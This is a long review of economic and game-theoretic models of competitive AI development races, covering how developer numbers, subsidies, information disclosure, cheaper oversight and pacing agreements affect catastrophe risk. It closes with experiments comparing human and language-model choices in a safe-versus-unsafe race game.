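Polborn, one of the same economists, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) found that the danger is greatest with two competitors and that adding more makes each of them more careful.

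In his model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe that strikes everyone. The player with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for all. Any stricter player can loosen its restrictions to the same level and gain strength without adding to the risk, so in equilibrium every player chooses the same level. The player who values winning most determines which levels are stable, so more careful players end up taking risks that suit that player.

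When risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *N*²/(*N* − 1) · (1 + π/*N*)/(*m* · π))

*N* is the number of players, and π is the value of winning on a scale where the catastrophe causes a loss of 1. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how strongly the outcome favours the player with the stronger technology.

Suppose the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. If decisiveness is 3, two players accept a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe. If it is 30, they accept 42 percent. Fear of catastrophe restrains players only weakly when a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. These figures describe the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which every player is as reckless as possible, because no player can lower the risk by tightening its own restrictions alone.

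Extra players reduce the risk because loosening safety slightly becomes less likely to change who wins. The gain from loosening is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.09 with ten. The harm to each player from a catastrophe stays nearly the same because, as Polborn points out, dying is just as bad for a player however many others die.

This result depends on who can cause the catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can. If we put that assumption into Polborn's model and keep everything else the same, a player that loosens its restrictions adds to the risk only when it wins. That happens half the time with two players but a tenth of the time with ten, so most of the deterrent disappears as the number of players grows. The right-hand column below shows this reference's calculation for that case, with a decisiveness of 3 and a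 prize worth a tenth of the loss.

| Players | Risk if any player can cause the catastrophe | Risk if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 20% |

Several companies now have comparable AI systems in use at the same time, which fits Polborn's assumption better than a race with one dangerous winner. But he also assumes that the danger point is the same for everyone, so ten developers with equal restrictions are no more dangerous than one. If each developer's risk were independent, more competitors would again mean more danger, even if each was more careful. Ten developers at 2.6 percent each would create a total risk of 23 percent, compared with 13 percent for two at 6.7 percent each.

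*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) combines risks differently, treating overall safety as a weighted sum of the winner's and loser's precautions. Giving the loser more weight made the race more dangerous, because losers tend to be weaker developers that cut more corners, and because each developer can rely partly on the other's precautions. In these models, merging companies improves safety under some assumptions about how their risks combine and reduces it under others, so the models don't support a general rule that fewer developers are safer.

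### Cheaper chips and subsidies

Governments and chip makers can influence a race by changing the price of computation. Jensen and colleagues studied this effect using their formula for the odds of avoiding disaster. In the formula, α measures how much computation improves safety, β measures how much it improves performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises.

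Cheaper chips let a developer expand both uses of computation at once. In the earlier example, where α and β were both one half, an equal expansion made the developer less safe when θ was 2. If θ were one half, it would make the developer safer. The threshold for θ is α/β, which is 1 in this example.

Developers need not expand both uses equally, so Jensen and colleagues simulated what competing developers would choose. For identical developers, they found the same threshold, with a higher price for everyone making the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

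Subsidizing a single developer has less predictable effects. A very large subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the sponsor wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety, but a small one can increase the danger. Jensen and colleagues add that the result for large subsidies assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without rivals.

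A sponsor offering a moderate subsidy has to decide whether to help the leader or the laggard. Jensen and colleagues simulated two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and let the subsidised developer buy computation at half price. When safety greatly reduces performance, helping the laggard makes the race closer, and both developers cut corners on safety. Helping the leader widens the gap and puts the leader under less pressure. If the trade-off between safety and performance is extremely strong, the safest choice is to subsidise neither.

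Helping the laggard is better when safety reduces performance only slightly and either developer could cause a disaster. Two evenly matched developers then both stay careful, whereas a wide gap would push the weaker one to take chances. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better only when θ is below −1, meaning that better performance makes safety much easier.

Whether letting a laggard catch up raises or lowers the risk depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows over time. At each step, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk.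 If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys a risky version while still behind, so letting it catch up lowers the risk.

Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level with each other have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is somewhat behind can win only by taking a shortcut.

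Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the developer more worried about safety is reliably better for safety only in a narrow case, where just the winner can cause a disaster and that developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does. If the two developers' beliefs differ only somewhat, the subsidy can reduce safety.

When a disaster would hurt one developer more than the other, subsidising the less careful developer is often better than subsidising the more careful one. A subsidy to the more careful developer pushes its rival to cut corners, and the careful one may be unable to offset the lost safety. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy instead, it faces less pressure, and its rival gives up little safety in response.

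Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many sets of parameter values but did not prove them. Developers in their model also cannot leave the race, though a large subsidy to a competitor might persuade a real company to do so. The broad pattern is more useful than any precise threshold. Help that creates a close race is dangerous when safety is expensive, and small subsidies can have the opposite effect from large ones.

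### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams behave more safely when they know less. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* · *e*. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

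*s* = µ/(*e* · *n*)

If this comes out above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities, including its own, and the risk is zero. The average risk rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if both capabilities are public. But when enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk is lower with public capabilities (67 percent) than when each team knows only its own (78 percent).

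According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, disclosure can lead rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or to drastically reduce safety if they learn that they are close. In the example with a µ of 2, the leader can choose complete safety if the teams discover a lead of 1.2, but if they discover a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

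The balance between these effects depends on the race's decisiveness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, so two teams that know they are close have a strong incentive to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome and find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the earlier draft, Emery and colleagues explain that in less decisive races, most developers who know their relative position spend more on safety because cutting it gains them less, while those who don't know keep taking risks.

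Leading AI companies know a lot about each other because they publish test scores and sell their models. Ho and colleagues found that the best models are close in capability, so the companies mostly learn from disclosure that the race is tight. How dangerous that is depends on whether a lead of a few months decides anything important. In the chatbot market it probably doesn't, since customers can switch when a better model appears. But it might if a company could use its AI to speed up its own research enough to make a short lead permanent. In the models of a single decision, how decisive a lead would be is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for AI.

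Information can also be part of a bargain. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Stafford and Trager in which the leader shares some of its technology if the laggard leaves the race. The leader has a reason to offer this deal only when it is far enough ahead in capability.

### Whether cheaper oversight lowers risk

Cheaper oversight lowers risk if developers would build the same systems anyway. In the adapted version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 runs a 40 percent risk when *k*, the price of safety, is 1. If *k* falls to 0.8, the risk falls to 25 percent. The leader chooses complete safety before the price reaches zero, because it loses the prize if its own AI fails and so has some reason to make it safe. The developers in the earlier budget example cared more about the lead than about the harm, so they skipped oversight however low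 its price.

Developers may respond to safer technology by deploying more dangerous versions of it, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In their model, making one version of a technology safer lowers the risk for anyone already using it, but it also tempts players who had been holding back.

Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for a developer. Its older system carries a 2 percent risk of disaster and its newer one 20 percent, so switching adds an expected loss of 18. If the newer system's competitive advantage is worth 10, the developer keeps using the older one. If better safeguards then cut the newer system's risk to 10 percent, switching adds an expected loss of only 8, so the developer switches and the actual risk rises from 2 percent to 10. If the rivalry were bitter enough to make the advantage worth 30, the developer would have used the newer system from the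 start, and the same safeguards would halve its risk from 20 percent to 10.

| Risk of the newer system | Actual risk, moderate rivalry | Actual risk, bitter rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% (keeps the older system) | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

Stafford and colleagues likewise find that beyond a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers the total risk. That level is lower when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already taking risks that others would take only if the technology were safer. Even so, enmity in their model either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

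Risk compensation is a separate problem from harm to outsiders, because the developer in this example bears the full loss of 100 from a disaster and still switches.

Cheaper oversight can also fail to help if it comes from AI agents that make capability research cheaper too. A fall in the price of these agents resembles a fall in the price of chips. Jensen and colleagues' condition then applies, and developers can end up less safe if safety becomes much harder as performance rises.

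For systems at today's frontier, cheaper oversight probably reduces risk. The inconclusive biological-weapons tests of 2025 showed that companies already deploy systems whose dangers they can't rule out, so better safeguards can reduce existing risk. Risk compensation is a greater danger with systems that developers still hold back as too dangerous. Cutting the risk of such a system from 20 to 10 percent could persuade a company to release it.

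## Races over time against a slower-moving safety standard

Real developers release new systems every few months and change their plans as they go, so one can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. A model of a single decision leaves this out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment. In this model, rivals can restrain each other without an outside rule, provided that disaster threatens their own profits enough.

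### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full-speed race). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. A firm that races eventually rises above the threshold. A firm can also pace, which means moving at speed *g* and staying level with the threshold.

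No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has yet occurred. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold rises to the frontier.

A firm's profit at any moment is

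exp(α · *A* − β · *A′*)

where *A* is its own capability and *A′* is its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing in this model, and the firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose α is 0.20, β is 0.10, *r* is 0.15 and *g* is 0.5, with all rates per year, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. The firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow by 0.05 a year without risk, so each firm is worth

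1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, profits grow by 0.10 a year, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate. Each firm is then worth 1 / (0.05 + λ). The two values are equal when λ is 0.05, and below that hazard racing is worth more.

A hazard of 0.05 a year adds up to a 39 percent chance of disaster in ten years, so firms with these numbers would race at a risk that most outsiders would find appalling. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, and note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to others.

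### When racing and pacing are both stable

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader can wait for it. Once the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move along with it. They pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it.

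| Hazard rate | In the example | Which strategies are an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.10 | Pacing only |

When both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gains less from its own progress but is also hurt less by its rival's, so its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a firm slows alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps advancing. This difference creates the middle region, which is wider when a rival's progress hurts more.

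At a hazard of 0.08, each firm is worth 10 if both pace and 7.7 if both race. But if one firm paces while the other races forever, the cautious firm is worth only 4.3. Its rival's system becomes the frontier, so the hazard is the same as if both raced, and the cautious firm loses ground. Racing can therefore persist even though both firms would be better off if both paced, because neither expects the other to slow down. A firm with a lead has somewhat more power, since slowing down holds the frontier back until its rival catches up.

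Fudenberg and Koh also show that firms in the middle region can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Both pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. This kind of cooperation need not be safe, however, because under some conditions the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

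The firms also have to pause early. At a hazard of 0.08, they would pause for up to about 2.3 years to let safety catch up. If catching up took any longer, the lost growth and the danger during the pause would outweigh the benefit, and both firms would race from then on. In this example, about 2.3 years of racing from the threshold creates a gap that would take that long to close. After that, even rivals that trusted each other completely would have no commercial reason to stop.

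### Whether faster safety progress ends the race

With a constant hazard, faster safety progress can end the race. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.01 and 0.02, so a hazard of 0.08 now rules out perpetual racing. As *g* approaches 1, both cutoffs fall towards zero.

The result is different if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance between the frontier and the threshold. Racing then remains an equilibrium for a range of hazards however close *g* comes to 1. As safety comes closer to matching the firms' speed, racing brings less extra profit compared with pacing, but the added danger shrinks too because the gap opens more slowly.

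Suppose each unit of distance adds 0.008 to the yearly hazard and the other numbers stay the same. Racing is then an equilibrium at every value of *g*. Ten years of racing from the threshold carry an 18 percent risk of disaster if *g* is 0.5, but about 4 percent if *g* is 0.9. Faster safety progress doesn't end the race in this case, but it removes most of the danger, which is arguably what matters.

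### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals may learn of an advance only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and release. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can race undetected for the length of the lag. When its rival responds, both firms move at full speed, so the rival can no longer close the gap.

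In the middle region, pacing therefore continues only if the lag is short enough. The table shows the longest lag that still allows pacing, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula with *r* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.5.

| Hazard rate per year | α = 0.20, β = 0.10 | α = 1.00, β = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 12 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.06 | 26 months | 2.6 months |
| 0.08 | 98 months | 7 months |

The difference between α and β is 0.10 in both columns, so pacing together has the same value in each, as does racing together. But a rival's progress hurts nine times as much in the right-hand column, which makes a secret lead far more valuable. Two firms that each kept a finished model in-house for six months could sustain pacing in every case in the left-hand column, but only at the highest hazard in the right-hand one.

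Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. The evaluator is useful even if it never finds a dangerous ability, because it can assure each firm that its rival has not sped up. Armstrong and colleagues found that shared information could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model had no later chance to respond to what they learned.

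### Three developers and one prize

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much faster competing AI developers advance than they would under a common speed rule, and why. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers devotes a constant share of its computation to capability research, another 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

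A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a prize worth half of the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Delay reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. At the baseline rate, one extra year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The developers also spend longer with dangerous systems, however, so Gan calculates the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay. He calls this the value of a month. A developer accepts another month only if this value is at least

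*N* · *r* + κ · (*N* − 1) · π

*N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize favours early arrival, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains *N* because each developer counts only one *N*th of the hazard it adds. The second term is the reward for getting ahead of the others. With Gan's numbers, the first term is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percent a month, and the second is 7.5 percent. A rule that maximised the developers' joint profit would require a hazard reduction of only 0.25 percent.

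| Case | Computation used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly bans capability research. Takeoff still ends after 69 months because the developers' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. For the same reason, a milder rule, such as halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

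The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the advantage of arriving first closes 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the gap, but this share depends on the order of the calculation. If each developer first has to count all of the hazard from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent with that advantage still in place. Removing the advantage after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing it closes 65 percent of the gap.

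The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same gain, including a better chance at the prize. With only one of the causes, developers would move much more slowly than in the full race.

### How far to trust the calibration

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and these figures are judgements, not measurements. He also assumes that racing developers put half of their computation into research, and he chooses κ, the strength of the market's reward for early arrival, to produce that result rather than measuring it. If developers hurry for some other reason, such as a belief that AI will soon cure diseases, he will have wrongly attributed that speed to the contest.

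The split between the two causes also depends on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 44 percent on average. The failure to count the whole hazard then becomes the larger cause on average.

The calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and uncounted hazard are then enough to push developers past the assumed research share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. He argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Still, someone who thinks that even this scenario carries only a 10 percent risk cannot use his split.

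The calibration also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls into fewer months, so each extra month with a dangerous system reduces safety more. At a research share of 50 percent, a developer would do better to nearly stop or to go as fast as possible. But when Gan keeps κ at its original value instead of refitting it, developers in a 9- or 12-month takeoff still race at the maximum speed the model allows.

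No value of κ fits if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having dangerous systems in use rather than from training new ones, or if a 12-month pause at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent. And if developers learned nothing from safety research over time, delay would only prolong their exposure, so even a common rule would not slow them down.

### More safety work without a limit on speed

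Gan also tests a rule that raises every developer's safety share but does not set their speed. At a safety share of 25 percent, five times the original, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a coordinated speed, it is 4.1 percent. Part of the difference arises because developers under the rule alone respond to the safer conditions by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, all the computation they have left.

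Better safety research has a similar effect. If developers learned 25 percent more from each month of it, the risk at their original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of the improvement. The states in Stafford and colleagues' model similarly took more risks once a technology became safer. Most of the benefit remains, so the result is not an argument against better safety research.

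Gan applies this to the White House Accord, which likewise sets no limit on speed. In his model, the accord can reduce risk through safety work but does not slow the race, because each developer still gains just as much from going faster. He adds that the model does not measure monitoring and oversight processes. This is a large omission, since an auditor's report could persuade a company's board to delay a release, which cannot happen in the model.

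One developer's restraint lowers the risk, but by less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three cuts its research share to the coordinated 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. However, when the prize is small relative to what developers keep even if they lose, rivals can respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

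Gan's most surprising result is that open source can slow developers to the coordinated pace without a rule. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier and nobody can get ahead, which ends the contest. Each developer's research also moves everyone's frontier, so each developer weighs the benefit and danger of its research in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

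Real releases are much less complete. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that part. Foreign rivals can also use what a developer publishes. Gan's model counts only the danger that developers lose control of their systems, not the danger that people use an openly available system to do harm. His result explains why secrecy encourages racing, but it only weakly supports publishing everything.

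### Short races and long ones

Gan's developers compete for a prize at the end, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no finish line. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how much the distance to the finish matters. The race has a fixed number of rounds, each of which brings a small benefit, and the first player to finish takes a large prize. Players who skip safety work move *s* times as fast and avoid its cost, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings.

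A player can always be safe, always be reckless, or start safe and then copy its opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy in advance, so successful strategies spread through the population.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the benefits along the way. Two players share it if both are safe or both are reckless. A reckless pair finishes *s* times sooner, but each player keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster. The group as a whole is therefore better off playing safe when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a reckless player who meets a safe one takes the entire prize, so safety spreads by imitation only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

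If skipping safety makes a player 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, players would be better off playing safe but mostly become reckless. At a risk of 75 percent, for example, reckless play prevails 81 percent of the time. The copying strategy doesn't help, because a copier that plays safe in the first round falls behind and never wins the prize.

In a very long race, the prize matters little compared with the benefits of each round, and copying the opponent works well. A reckless player gains an advantage over a copier in the first round, but after that the copier is equally reckless. In two simulations with the same 75 percent risk, reckless play had a share of only 13 and 20 percent. Copying did better than constant safety when monitoring was poor, because a copier could respond to a reckless rival that no regulator had caught.

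The threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is similar to copying. Han and colleagues' result suggests that it would fail if developers believed a decisive breakthrough was a few months away, because a rival's later retaliation would hardly matter to them. The belief can have this effect even if it is wrong. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version of Han and colleagues' paper, warns that belief in a race can make the race real. In an article for The Conversation, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate.

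Han and colleagues also warn against regulating too much. In the example, when the risk is below 33 percent, the players are collectively better off being reckless, because they gain more from the extra speed than they lose from the danger. This comparison counts only the players' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harms outsiders, safety can be the better outcome at a much lower risk.

### When the rivals are states

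Models of competing states mostly repeat these patterns, but two of them address whether fear of disaster can stop a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI. The key variable is how bad losing control would be compared with the benefit of a safe win, which the model sets at 1.

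For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a joint moratorium is stable when the loss is at least 1.6 times the benefit of winning. A joint race is stable unless the loss is more than 8.9 times the benefit. Between these cutoffs, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the loser would still get 30 percent of the benefit, the cutoffs fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

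Unequal states face a different problem, because the leader may pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both paused. When the loss from disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the benefit of winning, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader avoids a permanent conflict of this kind by letting its rival catch up. A company might accept that for profit, but a state might consider it a threat to its security.

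Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that people increasingly fear the loss of control. These are evidence of concern, but they don't measure how much danger a government would accept to stay ahead. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

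*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes the opposite, that fear of catastrophe does not deter the players, because the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision. Smaller disasters would not deter them either. The disagreement comes mainly from what a player expects its rival to do. In *Strategic Preemption*, the rival is expected to accelerate by default, so a state that waits still faces the catastrophe and also loses the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival slows down, so restraint can improve safety.

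The papers therefore do not settle whether greater danger slows a race. It can when players are able to detect a rival's restraint and respond to it. But if they expect the rival to race regardless, more fear may change nothing, unless one player's slowdown reduces the danger by itself.

### What the models hold fixed

| Model | What the players choose | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment | Speed of safety progress |
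| Gan | One constant share for capability research | Share and productivity of safety research |
| Han and colleagues | Safe, reckless or copying play | Length of the race and risk of recklessness |
| Roussel and colleagues | A single choice to race or pause | 15 percent risk if a racing state wins |

None of these models lets a developer choose how much to spend on evaluation and learn more about its system as a result. If Gan's developers could choose their safety share, they would do too much safety work. Serving customers earns them nothing in his model, so they would move all the computation used for it into safety research. Gan avoids this by fixing the safety share, so his results show how developers respond to a given safety budget but not how large a budget they would set.

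In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always know exactly how far the frontier is from the threshold. Real developers have to estimate that distance, and in Bova and colleagues' model the estimates are too low. Two firms could believe they were keeping pace with the threshold when both were above it. Better evaluation would help them notice, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model evaluation only reveals a rival's progress.

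Because the speed of safety is fixed, the firms also cannot buy more of it. Suppose they could. With a constant hazard, a firm in a permanent race is worth 1 / (0.05 + λ), and *g* does not appear in this formula. Faster safety progress would bring such a firm nothing as long as the frontier stayed above the threshold. (If the hazard rose with distance, it would bring the firm something.)

For firms that pace, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase each firm's value from 10 to about 11.1 years of current profit. A research programme that achieved this at a cost of 1.5 years of current profit would be worthwhile for the two firms together, but neither would pay for it alone, since each would gain only 1.1. They would have to share the cost, and they would have a reason to do so only if each already expected the other to pace.

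## What players in experiments and AI developers have done

In most race models, a player cuts back on safety because of what a rival has done or might do. Researchers can test part of this claim by having people play a small race game and recording every choice. The conduct of AI companies provides a second test, where the stakes are much higher but choices are much less well recorded.

### People in a two-player race

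Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 to Safe's 1 against a safe opponent and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players could not plan for the ending. The expected length was nine rounds.

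The player who got further won 100 points, and tied players got half each. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Setbacks could also hit players who tied, but not losers, who kept their small payments from each round.

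Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 participants in three groups, which faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Before the experiment, they predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who took more risks in a separate gambling task would choose it more often. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later, and from the second round on its choices did not differ significantly from those of the other groups either.

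The rules may explain why the maximum mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected points in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Player's choices | Opponent's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
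| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who never does wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, choosing Unsafe once carries only a 10 percent risk and raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99. It was therefore profitable in every group, as long as the opponent did not respond.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices, the most reliable predictor of a player choosing Unsafe was that the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This raised the odds by 80 to 90 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 65 percent. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

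The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for one who was level. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

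Every group faced a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. A group that raced alone, or for no prize, would have tested that. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the results don't show how people treat harm to outsiders. Players also saw exactly how much risk their opponent had taken, whereas AI companies rarely know this about each other. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that people match a rival's recklessness when they can see it, and that their general taste for risk has less effect on their choices.

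### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 60 times, and the researchers compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
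|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano played 95 percent of its races in three mostly safe patterns and Claude Opus 5 used only two.

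The best predictor of a player's choices also varied. It was the opponent's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. These differences show that the rules of a race do not determine how its players behave. Seven players with the same incentives chose Unsafe at rates ranging from 17 to 83 percent.

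The theory did no better at predicting what players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies. With strong copying, the simulation predicts Unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. People in the experiment showed no such drop. The simulation matched their behavior best when copying was weak and simulated players often changed strategy at random.

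It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not one of the seven. Its answers about the rules were correct 97 percent of the time, but its answers about the new state of the race after a move were correct only 22 percent of the time, and those about the expected payoff 17 percent. In another test, a card showing the correct arithmetic for each choice raised Unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent, though the margins of error overlap.

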